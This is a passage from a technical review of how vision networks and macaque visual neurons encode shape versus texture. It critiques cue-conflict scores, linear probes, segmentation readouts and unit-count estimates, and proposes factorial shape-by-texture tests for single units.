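The researchers scored the conflict images, including those whose masked backgrounds raised the networks' shape bias, with a corrected formula from Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*. The formula multiplies the ordinary shape bias by the share of all images that the network labels by shape, then takes the square root. An AlexNet with random weights has an ordinary shape bias of 0.466 but labels only 5.75% of images by shape, so its corrected score is √(0.466 × 0.0575) = 0.164. The correction lowers the scores of networks that recognise almost nothing, but texture answers still affect the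 score. If a network labels 20 of 100 images by shape and 60 by texture, its corrected score is 0.22. If the texture answers fall to 20 and the shape answers stay at 20, the score rises to 0.32.

New features could appear where two pieces of an anagram meet, and a network might identify the animal from those without using the overall arrangement. The BagNets' near-chance scores make this unlikely for features up to 33 pixels across. But the pieces are 64 pixels wide, and a wolf's head assembled from a few of them might be enough to name the wolf. A high score therefore shows that a network uses relations between fairly distant parts, but not necessarily the form of the whole animal. The black paint could also confuse some networks, although Doshi and colleagues report that even low-scoring networks can name individual pictures correctly.

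### How far apart do the related parts have to be?

In a transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, so Doshi and colleagues could test the role of distance by restricting which patches could attend to each other. They did this one layer at a time in the trained DINOv2 network, which divides a picture into patches 14 pixels wide. When each patch could attend only to patches one or two steps away, the configural shape score fell sharply, especially if the restricted layer was in the middle of the network. When each patch could attend only to more distant patches, the score hardly changed. The transformer trained with labels, which already had a low score, was less affected.

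Two steps are only 28 pixels, less than half the width of a puzzle piece, so "long-range" attention in this sense includes links within a single piece. The experiment still shows that DINOv2 needs more than a patch's immediate surroundings.

Doshi and colleagues also compared each layer's activations for pairs of pictures that shared the same pieces, the same animal or neither. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar activations. Just past the middle, activations for pictures of the same animal began to resemble each other more, and by the last layers sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar activations in every layer. In its final layer, two wolves built from different pieces had slightly more similar activations than a wolf and an elephant. This could be because their parts were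 arranged similarly or because the parts themselves were similar.

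## Do the layers inside encode shape that the output ignores?

An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 labelled 15.7% of the conflict images by shape. Hermann and colleagues froze that network and trained a simple classifier on the activations of its last convolutional layer. The classifier named the shape correctly in 66.2% of its test images, so the layer contains a good deal of information about shape that the network's labels do not reflect. It is less clear how much of that information concerns an object's overall form. One published estimate is that 349 of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's last stage encode shape, though this figure is not really a count of units.

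### Why the label cannot answer the question

The final layer of a ResNet-50 computes 1,000 category scores, each a weighted sum of the same 2,048 activations. A unit that responds to elephant skin can therefore outweigh one that responds to a cat's contours. In that case, the network produces the same label as it would if it had no contour unit.

Comparing activations between pictures, as Doshi and colleagues did with their anagrams, avoids the final layer but can miss shape information. If most of the variation in a layer comes from texture, two pictures with the same texture will have similar activations even if some units reliably distinguish their shapes. A trained readout can detect those units because training gives more weight to units that help with the task.

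### Naming shapes and textures from frozen layers

Hermann and colleagues used an AlexNet and a ResNet-50, both trained on centre crops of ImageNet photographs. For each layer they tested, they trained one linear classifier to classify the conflict images by shape and another to classify them by texture. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

In AlexNet's last pooling layer, the classifiers reached 77.9% accuracy for shape and 65.6% for texture. Shape was easier to recover than texture in all the convolutional layers, although texture accuracy rose from layer to layer. In the fully connected layers, shape accuracy fell while texture accuracy kept rising. In ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, the classifiers reached 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape accuracy dropped after the network averaged each channel over all positions, which discards where features occur. Hermann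 and colleagues suggest that the classification layers of these networks remove shape information.

The split between training and test images may have made shape look easier than texture. Some source pictures were held out for testing, and the test sets contained 483 of the 1,200 images on average. Setting aside one shape picture and one texture photograph per category, and testing on every image that uses either, would give almost exactly that number. If the images were split this way, only about a quarter of the test images had a shape picture that was new to the classifier, whereas about five sixths had a new texture photograph. For most test images, the shape classifier would already have trained on the same shape picture with a different texture. This does not affect the fall in shape accuracy towards the output, since every layer had the same test.

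Hermann and colleagues also labelled each conflict image by its five nearest neighbours in a layer, leaving out images made from the same source pictures. In the second-to-last layer of a standard ResNet-50, this method gave the texture category for 60.5% of the images and the shape category for 4.3%. In AlexNet's last pooling layer, it gave texture for 12.6%, shape for 10.2% and neither for 75.8%. Yet a linear classifier correctly identified 77.9% of the shapes from the same layer of a similar AlexNet. Distances between activations can therefore miss shape information that a linear classifier can extract.

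### Recovering an object's outline

Naming an object's category is a coarse test of shape, because an ear may be enough to identify a cat. Islam and colleagues instead defined shape as the object's silhouette and tested whether a readout could recover it. They froze a network and trained one or three small convolutional layers on its activations to mark each pixel as object or background. A second readout was trained to label each pixel as one of 20 object categories or as background. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset in which people have outlined the objects.

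The score is the overlap between the predicted and the true region, divided by the total area they cover. If both regions contain 100 pixels and share 80, the score is 80 / 120, or 67%. Islam and colleagues averaged this score over the classes. The table gives their results for ResNet-50. Readouts on ordinary photographs had three layers.

| Training of the network | Outline, ordinary photographs | Category, ordinary photographs | Outline, stylised | Category, stylised |
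|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 58.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
| ImageNet | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 77.8 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 9.0 |
| Together with the readout | 82.2 | 68.1 | – | – |

The frozen ImageNet network came within 2.4 points of a network trained to find the outlines, although its own training never required it to locate anything. Its outline score had already reached 97% of its final value after 10 of the 90 passes through ImageNet.

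Some of this performance comes from the readout. When the readout had one layer instead of three, the outline score was 70.6 for the ImageNet network, 48.0 for random weights and 80.2 for the network trained together with its readout. The ImageNet network's activations are clearly more useful than random ones, but the readout can't simply copy the outline from them.

Islam and colleagues also trained one-layer readouts on each of ResNet-50's five stages. The outline score rose from 44.7 in the first stage to 70.8 in the fourth and stayed there in the fifth. The category score kept rising, from 33.9 in the fourth stage to 50.9 in the fifth. The first stage's outline score is no better than the 48.0 from the last stage of a random network, although they describe the amount of shape in the early stages as surprising. Combining all five stages gave 77.3, so the early stages do add information,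 probably precise positions that the coarser later maps have lost.

A more basic problem is that a network can find a silhouette without encoding shape. In a photograph of a cat on grass, a readout could produce a good mask from local texture alone, by marking furry positions as object and grassy ones as background. A BagNet would be a useful comparison because it is limited to small patches of the image. If readouts on a BagNet recovered the outlines almost as well, the masks would be little evidence that a network encodes shape.

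Stylised photographs make this strategy harder, since one texture covers both the object and its surroundings. The ImageNet network's outline score fell to 45.7, and its category score to 8.5. This would be expected if its masks depended largely on texture. However, the readouts seem to have learned from ordinary photographs, so the drop may also reflect activations unlike those they were trained on. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* found that readouts on several transformers still worked after the textures were randomised, so not all vision networks have this problem.

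The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet did better on stylised photographs but slightly worse on ordinary ones, so its strong preference for shape did not make silhouettes easier to recover from ordinary photographs. On stylised photographs, it scored 60.3 for locating the object but only 26.4 for identifying which category the object's pixels belonged to, so the readouts often found the object without recovering its category.

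### Estimating the number of units that encode shape

Islam and colleagues also estimated how much of a layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They paired images from Stylized Pascal VOC 2012, in which every photograph appears in the same five textures. A shape pair is one photograph in two textures, and a texture pair is two photographs of different categories in the same texture.

If a unit encodes shape, its activation should be similar for the two pictures in a shape pair. Write $z_i^a$ and $z_i^b$ for the activation of unit $i$ on the first and second picture. The correlation over many pairs is

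$$\rho_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i^a, z_i^b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i^a)\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i^b)}}$$

Suppose a unit's activations on the first pictures of four shape pairs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its activations on the second pictures are 2, 1, 4 and 3. High values tend to go with high values, and the correlation is 0.6. If the unit responded only to texture, its activation on the first picture of a pair would not help predict its activation on the second.

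The justification for using correlation comes from mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If a unit's activations follow a bell curve, then

$$\mathrm{MI}(z_i^a, z_i^b) \geq -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho_i^2)$$

For a correlation of 0.6, the bound is about 0.22 using natural logarithms. The bound is only approximate for real units, because a network that sets negative values to zero produces activations whose distribution is far from a bell curve.

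To go from correlations to numbers of units, Islam and colleagues used a method from *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020). Shape and texture each receive a score $s$ based on their correlations, and a third factor, the residual, receives the highest possible score and stands for everything else. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares of the layer:

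$$\text{share}_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_{\text{shape}}} + e^{s_{\text{texture}}} + e^{s_{\text{residual}}}}$$

Multiplying each share by the number of units gives the estimate. In the last stage of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the estimate was 349 for shape and 692 for texture, which leaves 1,007 for the residual. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, it was 536 for shape and 477 for texture. Nearly all the change was in the last two of the five stages.

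### What the figure of 349 measures

The softmax assigns every factor a share above zero, so 349 is not a count of units found to be selective for shape. The share assigned to a factor with no correlation depends on how the scores are scaled.

Islam and colleagues and Esser and colleagues both describe a factor's score as the sum of its correlations over all units, and the residual's score as the number of units. With 2,048 units, a factor with zero correlation would have a weight of $e^0 = 1$ against the residual's $e^{2048}$, so it would be assigned almost no units. But on this reading, a share of 349 units would require an average correlation of about 0.9995 across shape pairs, which is not believable for a network whose activations depend strongly on texture.

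*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, which applies the same method to 624 networks, instead defines the score as the average correlation and sets the residual's score to 1. The printed figures make sense on this reading. If shape and texture both had zero correlation, each would get

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1 + e} = 21.2\%$$

of the layer, or 434 of 2,048 units. If texture keeps the score that its 692 units imply, a shape correlation of zero would give 366 units. The reported 349 is lower than either.

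Esser and colleagues found the same effect in a classifier they trained to name handwritten digits printed in random colours. Colour hardly affected the classifier, but the method still assigned 11 of the layer's 64 dimensions to colour. They used this count to decide how much room to give each concept in a second network that translates activations into separate factors. They argue that networks spread a concept over many units, so a single unit has no meaning of its own, and they did not claim that 11 particular units encoded colour.

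The averages can be worked out from the published numbers of units, assuming this scaling:

| Network | Shape units | Texture units | Implied shape correlation | Implied texture correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 276 | 841 | −0.22 | 0.90 |
| BagNet-33 | 284 | 825 | −0.20 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 349 | 692 | −0.06 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-152 | 371 | 661 | −0.01 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

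The negative values probably arise because there are only five textures. The two pictures in a shape pair never share a texture, so if the first has the texture that a unit responds to most, the second must have one that it responds to less. For a unit that responds only to texture, this produces a correlation of −1/4, which is close to BagNet-9's value.

ResNet-50's −0.06 is therefore compatible with some response to shape. If a unit's activation is the sum of a texture effect, a shape effect and other influences, the implied correlations mean that shape accounts for about 10% of the variation in the ImageNet network's units and texture for 62%. After stylised training, shape accounts for about 40% and texture for 23%. This change is much larger than the rise from 349 to 536 units suggests. BagNet-9's 276 units would correspond to almost no response to shape.

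Even these percentages measure something broader than shape, because the pictures in a shape pair come from the same photograph. They also share the object's position and size, the layout of the background and every local contour that survived the restyling. For example, a unit that responds to a strong horizontal edge near the top of the picture would count as encoding shape.

Islam and colleagues accept that the absolute numbers depend on the baseline score and the normalisation, and defend only comparisons between networks. Those comparisons are reasonable. The shape estimate rises with receptive field size, depth and stylised training. In AlexNet, shape's share is highest in the last pooling layer, at 21.7%, and falls to 18.0% by the second fully connected layer. Texture's share rises from 23.8% to 30.6% between the same layers. Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern with a different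 method and different images.

Across the 624 networks, *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* reports a correlation of 0.66 between the conventional shape bias and shape's fraction of the combined shape and texture estimates. Networks whose second-to-last layer responds more to shape therefore tend to choose shape more often, though with many exceptions. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.91 between the shape and texture estimates, which it interprets as competition between the two kinds of feature. Part of this correlation comes from the method itself, because the shares must add up to one and a unit whose activation varies mostly with texture has little variation left to follow shape.

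### Keeping or removing the highest-ranked units

If the ranking of units by mutual information is meaningful, the top shape units should matter more than others for recovering shape. In one test, Islam and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked shape units or texture units, set all the others to zero, and trained new readouts. The shape units gave better outlines and categories for the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, while the texture units did so for the network trained on ImageNet.

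They took this as evidence that each network relies more on the units for its preferred cue. But the ImageNet network's readout found silhouettes better with texture units than with shape units. This supports the suspicion that a readout can use differences in texture to find an outline in an ordinary photograph.

In the second test, they removed the top units without retraining the readout. The table gives the scores after removing 300 units of each kind, about 15% of the layer.

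| Units removed | ImageNet: outline | ImageNet: category | Stylized-ImageNet: outline | Stylized-ImageNet: category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 61.6 | 38.0 | 58.6 | 25.8 |
| Texture | 66.3 | 37.6 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
| Residual | 62.9 | 40.0 | 62.3 | 30.1 |

Islam and colleagues emphasise that removing shape units hurt the Stylized-ImageNet network more than removing texture units did. Removing shape units did lower the category score by 2.1 points more, but removing texture units lowered the outline score more. In the ImageNet network, removing shape units damaged the outlines more, which is hard to reconcile with the first test.

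The kind of unit removed also mattered less than removing units at all. The ImageNet network's category score was 50.9 with all its units. Removing 300 residual units lowered it by 10.9 points, compared with 12.9 for shape units and 13.3 for texture units. The two networks' drops can't be compared directly, because the starting score listed for the ImageNet network comes from a one-layer readout, while the one for the Stylized-ImageNet network matches the score of a three-layer readout. The removals give only weak evidence that the ranking separates shape units from texture units.

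All these tests also measure how well a readout performs, not how well the network's own classifier does. Testing whether the shape units influence the labels would require removing them and checking whether ResNet-50 labeled conflict images by shape less often.

### Comparisons with people and other primates

In *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex*, researchers could decode both shape and texture from macaque neurons, but texture more accurately. ResNet-50's late layers resemble those neurons. The macaque results may not apply to people, and the experiment did not test which cue the animals would choose, but it suggests that the difference between people and CNNs may lie partly in how later stages use the information.

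*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* also compares networks with people, but on texture alone. It tests one CNN, VGG-19, and three transformers: CLIP's image encoder, DINOv2 and iGPT, which learned to generate images. The researchers made three synthetic versions of each of 5,640 texture photographs. The first and simplest is a pattern of black and white squares that reproduces correlations between neighbouring pixels. The second is a greyscale pattern that matches the statistics of a set of filters, and the third matches VGG-19's Gram matrices.

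To compare two networks, the researchers found each image's nearest neighbour in network A and checked how it ranked among that image's neighbours in network B. With $N$ images and $r_{ij}$ for the rank of image $j$ among the neighbours of image $i$, the information imbalance is

$$\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j:\; r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}$$

If each image's nearest neighbour in A is also its nearest in B, the value is close to 0. If that neighbour's rank in B is random, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the value is about 1. With 5,640 images, an average rank of 1,410 would give 0.5.

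The three transformers had similar representations of every kind of texture. VGG-19's representations were least like theirs for synthetic textures, closer for photographs of textures and closest for photographs of objects. A CNN and a transformer can therefore represent object photographs in much the same way but represent texture differently.

For the human comparison, 51 people saw three greyscale textures at once for 200 milliseconds and picked the odd one out. Two came from one set, such as the original photographs, and the third came from another. The design follows one that Jagadeesh and Gardner, among others, had used to study texture perception. The transformers' activations predicted people's performance better than VGG-19's did. However, people's choices could have depended on very simple differences between the sets, and all the textures came from a single class, "braided".

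The researchers suggest that architecture may explain the difference between VGG-19 and the transformers. They describe all four networks as trained on ImageNet, but the usual versions of CLIP and DINOv2 learned from far larger collections, without ImageNet's labels. With only one CNN in the comparison, the difference could equally come from the training. The difference also concerns only texture, and a network could represent braided patterns as people do while encoding very little about the shape of a cat.

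## What can cue-conflict images show about a single unit?

Cue-conflict images can show that a description of a unit is wrong. They can also show whether shape or texture changes the unit's activation more over the images tested. The test also needs matched images, in which shape and texture come from the same category. Without them, a unit that responds only when a category's shape and texture appear together can look as if it responds to neither.

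Descriptions of single units usually come from photographs. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the places where a unit is most active with image regions that people had outlined and labelled, and named the unit after the label with the greatest overlap. Newer methods have a language model describe the pictures that activate the unit most. Suppose such a method produces the description "this unit detects cat fur". In photographs, cat fur nearly always appears with a cat's ears, legs and outline, so the same pictures would fit "this unit detects the outline of a cat" equally well.

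### Crossing two shapes with two textures

A researcher can separate these descriptions by combining cat and elephant shapes with cat and elephant textures in all four ways. The table shows the activation each description predicts.

| Description | Cat shape, cat texture | Cat shape, elephant texture | Elephant shape, cat texture | Elephant shape, elephant texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects cat fur | high | low | high | low |
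| Detects a cat's outline | high | high | low | low |
| Detects either one | high | high | high | low |
| Detects only the two together | high | low | low | low |

The first and last columns, which correspond to ordinary photographs of cats and elephants, are identical for all four descriptions, so we can't use such photographs to distinguish between the descriptions.

All four kinds of image should go through style transfer. If the matched images were plain photographs, they would differ from the conflict images in image quality as well as in their cues, and a unit could respond to the difference in quality.

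The standard set of Geirhos and colleagues contains five images of each of the four kinds, but only if the researcher keeps the 80 matched images that most studies leave out. Five is very few, and because the source pictures were chosen at random, the cats with cat texture may not be the same cats as those with elephant texture. It would be better to combine each of the ten cat shapes and ten elephant shapes with all six textures, three from each animal, so that every shape appears equally often with every texture. This would give 20 × 6 = 120 images.

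### Two main effects and an interaction

Write $r_{ce}$ for the unit's average activation on images with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, and so on for the other three, with the shape always first. The main effect of texture is the average activation for cat texture minus the average for elephant texture:

$$T = \frac{r_{cc} + r_{ec}}{2} - \frac{r_{ce} + r_{ee}}{2}$$

The main effect of shape is the average for cat shapes minus the average for elephant shapes:

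$$S = \frac{r_{cc} + r_{ce}}{2} - \frac{r_{ec} + r_{ee}}{2}$$

The interaction measures how much the effect of texture depends on the shape:

$$I = (r_{cc} - r_{ce}) - (r_{ec} - r_{ee})$$

Here are four imaginary units.

| Unit | $r_{cc}$ | $r_{ce}$ | $r_{ec}$ | $r_{ee}$ | Texture | Shape | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly texture | 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Texture only | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
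| Needs both cues | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Either cue is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −9 |

The mainly-texture unit averages (10 + 8) / 2 = 9 for cat texture and (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 for elephant texture, a difference of 7. It averages 6.5 for cat shapes and 4.5 for elephant shapes, a difference of 2. Changing the texture from elephant to cat adds 7 whichever shape the image has, so the interaction is zero. "Detects cat fur" is a fair summary of this unit, though shape also has a small effect.

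For the unit that needs both cues, cat texture adds 9 to the response to a cat shape and nothing to the response to an elephant shape. The main effects of shape and texture are both 4.5, and the interaction of 9 distinguishes this unit from one that adds two independent effects.

Now suppose the researcher has activations only for the conflict images, in the two middle columns. The unit that needs both cues has an activation of 1 for each image, the same as for an elephant with elephant skin. It looks unresponsive, although it responds strongly to a cat with cat fur.

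The difference between the two conflict images is also less informative than it seems. Subtracting the formula for $S$ from the one for $T$ leaves

$$T - S = r_{ec} - r_{ce}$$

Conflict images therefore give the difference between the two main effects but not their sizes. The mainly-texture unit and the texture-only unit both have a difference of 5 (8 − 3 and 6 − 1), so conflict images can't show that shape affects the first but not the second.

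The interaction assumes that the effects of shape and texture add, so it can be nonzero when they multiply instead. Suppose a unit's activation for a cat shape is 12 with cat texture and 3 with elephant texture, and its activation for an elephant shape is 4 with cat texture and 1 with elephant texture. Cat texture multiplies the activation by four for either shape, but it adds 9 for the cat shape and 3 for the elephant shape, which gives an interaction of 6. A researcher who finds an interaction should check whether multiplying the two effects explains it before concluding that the unit needs both cues.

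### Textures inside outlines in monkey area V4

Physiologists have tested neurons with a larger version of this design. In *Neural Coding for Shape and Texture in Macaque Area V4*, Kim, Bair and Pasupathy (2019) recorded from 101 neurons in two macaques. The neurons were in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex that sends its output to the inferior temporal cortex. They first showed each neuron 225 plain shapes and 168 patches of texture. For 43 of the neurons, they then showed ten textures inside each of three outlines. One outline was a circle, and the other two were a shape that the neuron responded to strongly and a shape that it responded to weakly.

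They expressed the effect of each cue as its share of the variation in a neuron's responses:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

$SS_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of the squared differences between each response and the unit's average response. The mainly-texture unit has an average of 5.5 and an $SS_{\text{total}}$ of 53. Texture moves each response up or down by half of 7, so it accounts for 4 × 3.5² = 49 of the 53, or 92%. Shape accounts for the other 8%. For the unit that needs both cues, texture, shape and their interaction each account for a third.

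Some V4 neurons' responses varied mainly with shape, others' mainly with texture, and others' with both. Kim, Bair and Pasupathy predicted each neuron's 30 responses from its average response to each shape and its average response to each texture. The product of the two averages had a median correlation of 0.91 with the real responses, compared with 0.86 for their sum. They concluded that the neurons' tuning for shape and texture was largely separable, meaning that the shapes, ordered by how strongly a neuron responds to them, stay in much the same order whatever the texture, and vice versa.

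Neuron 8 in the study shows why shapes and textures had to be tested in combination. It responded to plain shapes with a concave contour at the top right. When textures appeared in circular patches, its responses barely varied between them (standard deviation 0.02, against 0.22 for shapes). Inside its preferred shape, however, it responded more to fine textures than to coarse ones. Researchers who tested shapes and textures only separately would have classified it as a shape neuron.

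A neuron that needs both cues can still have responses that correlate highly with the product. For the imaginary unit with activations of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the product of the averages has a correlation of 0.99 with the activations, and the sum has a correlation of 0.82. Capturing the one large response is enough for a high correlation. So the medians of 0.91 and 0.86 don't show that a typical V4 neuron would respond well to its preferred texture inside a shape it does not prefer.

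The choice of outlines may also make the effect sizes overstate the influence of shape. Kim, Bair and Pasupathy gave each neuron one outline that suited it and one that did not, which was likely to produce large differences in response, but they used the same ten textures for all the neurons. In the separate tests at the start of the experiment, which had no such selection, 52 of the 101 neurons responded significantly more to their best shape than to their best texture, and 19 did the reverse.

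### Curvature units in AlexNet

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, applied the physiologists' shape test to AlexNet. They presented 362 plain white shapes on black to 22,096 units, one for each distinct filter in the convolutional layers and every unit in the fully connected ones. They fitted each unit's activations with a model from V4 research that predicts the response from how sharply the contour curves at a particular angular position around the shape's centre. The model fitted many units about as well as it fits good examples of V4 neurons.

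But a good fit on plain shapes was sometimes misleading. Unit 113 in the second convolutional layer had a correlation of 0.78 with a model that responds to a sharp point at the upper left. Among patches of photographs, it responded most to lines in one direction, whether or not they were part of an object's boundary. Another unit in the same layer, which also fitted the curvature model, responded as well to the surfaces of a bedspread and a chair cushion as to the edges of objects.

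Moving the shapes also suggested that unit 113 did not respond to a point as part of an object. When the shapes were 13 pixels left of centre, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but its shape preferences were almost unrelated to those at the centre. V4 neurons generally keep their preferences when a shape moves within the receptive field. In AlexNet, only units in the last convolutional layer and the fully connected layers typically kept theirs as consistently as V4 neurons do.

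Units in the middle layers gave better evidence of selectivity for contours. One in the fifth convolutional layer responded most to upward points at the tops of objects, particularly wolves' ears and church steeples. These have similar contours but very different surfaces, so they provide part of a test that crosses shape with texture. The full test would also need images of wolf fur without the pointed ears.

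The plain shapes activated units in the fully connected layers much less than photographs did. Pospisil and colleagues compared each unit's strongest response to a photograph with its strongest response to a shape, using the ten units in each layer that most resembled V4 neurons. The response to the photograph was about twice as strong in the second to fourth convolutional layers, four to five times as strong in the first two fully connected layers, and more than eight times as strong in the output layer. They suggest that these deep units respond to several properties of a category at once, including its texture and colour as well as its shape.

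Pospisil and colleagues did not combine their shapes with textures, and they ask whether units and neurons that seem to encode curvature are also selective for the texture or colour of particular objects. The 2019 study of V4 likewise left joint coding in CNNs for future work. Testing for joint coding takes much less effort in a network than in an animal. A network gives the same activation every time it receives the same image, so the researcher needs no repeated trials and can test more shapes and textures instead.

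### Strong responses and varied responses

"This unit prefers texture to shape" can mean that the unit responds more strongly on average to textures than to shapes, or that its responses vary more across textures than across shapes. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated both in *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes*. They used a "digital twin" of V4, a network trained to predict activity recorded from three macaques as they viewed photographs. Each of its 3,048 outputs predicts the combined activity of about 100 neurons in a small square of cortex, and those neurons may respond differently from one another.

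Bian and colleagues presented the digital twin with shapes and textures modelled on those of the 2019 study. One index compares the average responses:

$$\frac{\bar{R}_{\text{texture}} - \bar{R}_{\text{shape}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{texture}} + \bar{R}_{\text{shape}}}$$

The other index makes the same comparison with standard deviations instead of averages. Across the outputs, the average-based index had a mean of −0.15, which leans towards shape, while the spread-based index had a mean of 0.18, which leans towards texture by the paper's interpretation. The two indices had a correlation of 0.83, so they mostly order the outputs the same way from shape to texture, but they probably classify some outputs near the middle differently. The formula printed for the spread-based index contradicts the paper's interpretation, because it gives positive values to shape. The high positive correlation with the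 other index suggests that the formula has the wrong sign and the interpretation is right.

Suppose a unit's activations are 5, 6 and 7 for three shapes and 1, 1 and 10 for three textures. Its average activation is higher for shapes (6) than for textures (4), but its activations vary far more across textures. Saying that the unit "detects cat fur" implies that cat fur activates it more than other textures do. The main effect of texture tests this directly, unlike a comparison of all textures with all shapes.

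Equal average responses can also hide information about shape. In *Selectivity of neurons in macaque V4 for object and texture images*, Lieber (2025) recorded V4 responses to photographs and to scrambled versions that kept the texture statistics. The neurons responded equally strongly to both, yet a classifier that used many neurons was 50% better at telling apart two photographs than two scrambled images. Measuring only each neuron's average response would have made V4 appear insensitive to the scrambling.

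An index based on weak responses is unreliable. One of the V4 outputs seemed to strongly prefer flat surfaces to solid-looking ones, with an index of −0.78 on a scale from −1 to 1. But its responses to those stimuli were only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.30 to 0.42 for photographs rich in texture, and Bian and colleagues doubt that the plain stimuli establish a real preference. When texture was added to the surfaces, about a quarter of the outputs switched between preferring solid and preferring flat, a kind of dependence that an interaction measures.

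### What the four images can and cannot settle

The test is best at ruling out descriptions of a unit. If a unit labelled "cat fur" has an activation of 10 on the two cat-shaped images and 1 on the other two, it follows shape, and the label is wrong. If its activation is 10 on the two images with cat fur and 1 on the other two, the result fits the label but doesn't prove it, because "fur", "orange" and "fine parallel lines" predict the same pattern.

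The test can also show which cue affects a unit more, but only for the images used. Cat fur and bare elephant hide look very different, whereas cats and elephants both have four legs, a head and a tail. If the elephant were replaced with a hairless cat, the shapes would hardly differ, and texture would have the larger effect on almost any unit. Shape might have the larger effect if the replacement were a long-furred rabbit. A texture effect of 7 and a shape effect of 2 therefore do not mean that texture is generally more important to the unit.

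Several other things can produce a misleading result, and each needs its own control.

**Colour and contrast.** Style transfer copies colour along with texture, as *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* points out. If the cats are ginger, a unit that responds to orange would give the pattern predicted for cat fur. To rule this out, the researcher can repeat the test in greyscale or give the cat and elephant textures the same distribution of colours. Contrast may also matter. *Neural Coding for Shape and Texture in Macaque Area V4* lists as a limitation that its textures had the same average brightness but not the same local contrast. In *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex*, Lee, Majaj and colleagues (2025) varied contrast and texture structure separately. Decoders could identify the structure independently of contrast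 from neurons in V2 and V4, but not from neurons in V1, the earliest visual area of the cortex. Early network layers may resemble V1, so contrast needs the most attention there.

A unit that appears to respond to texture may be responding to pieces of contour within it. This is less likely with fur and hide than with clocks or bottles, but fur and hide still contain lines. One check is to show each cue alone, using silhouettes and edge drawings for shape and cut patches for texture. Another is to rotate the textures. Kim, Bair and Pasupathy showed each texture at four angles in their main experiment, so that a neuron selective for one line direction would not be mistaken for one selective for texture.

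A unit with a small receptive field can show almost no shape effect even if it is sensitive to contours. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, receptive fields range from 11 to 163 pixels across, in an image 227 pixels wide. If a unit's receptive field lies entirely inside the cat's flank, changing the cat into an elephant changes almost nothing within it. Pospisil and colleagues made their shapes 32 pixels across to fit inside the receptive fields from the second layer onwards. Researchers using conflict images can shrink the object in the same way, or compare activations at positions along the contour with those inside the object and in the background.

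If the researcher averages a unit's activation over the whole image, the average will include the unit's response to the texture around the cat. Masking the background in white, as Tartaglini and colleagues did when testing whole networks, prevents this. So does using only the activations at positions inside the cat, as long as the receptive fields there don't extend beyond its outline.

Stylising a cat image with cat texture changes it less than stylising it with elephant skin. A unit that responds more to lightly altered images will therefore respond more to both matched combinations. Suppose this adds 2 to the mainly-texture unit's activation for each matched image, so that its four activations become 12, 3, 8 and 3. The main effects are still 7 and 2, but the interaction rises from 0 to 4, and the unit now seems to depend partly on the combination of cues. One check is to use other categories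 in the standard set. If the unit also responds more to a boat with boat texture than to a boat with oven texture, the advantage of matched images has little to do with cats. Another check is to make the four combinations by a different method, such as filling silhouettes with photographed textures.

Comparing only a few categories can make a unit seem more specific than it is. Elephants are an easy comparison for a unit that supposedly detects cat fur, because they have hardly any fur. Dogs and bears, also in the standard set, are a harder test. If the unit responds as much to bear fur as to cat fur, "fur" is the better description. The set has only three texture photographs per category, so a unit could also respond to an incidental feature of one picture, such as the direction of the light. Testing the unit on new photographs of cat fur would show whether the result holds beyond those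 three.

A single unit may respond both to cat fur and to something unrelated, such as car wheels. Testing it only on images of cats and elephants would miss the response to wheels, so the unit would look like a detector of cat fur alone. To check for such mixed responses, researchers can examine the unit's activations over a large and varied collection of images, including moderately high activations as well as the few highest.

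Units in a network's late layers may normally combine the shape and texture cues of a single category. *Parallel and Integrated Processing of Shape and Texture in Primate Inferotemporal cortex* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested macaque neurons with the textures of living and non-living things, such as fur and wood, and separately with their silhouettes. In the middle part of the inferior temporal cortex, one group of neurons strongly preferred animate textures and another strongly preferred animate shapes. Neurons further forward, at a later stage of processing, combined the two preferences. If late units in a network behave similarly, the sizes of the shape and texture effects and their interaction will often describe a unit better than the label "shape detector" or "texture detector".

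When a unit mixes features, its activation also doesn't identify the image. An activation of 8 in the mainly-texture unit could come from an elephant with cat fur or from a cat with slightly unusual fur. Lee and colleagues similarly point out that most neurons respond to several properties of an image, so a change in one neuron's response doesn't show which property changed. A decoder needs many neurons with different tuning to separate the properties.

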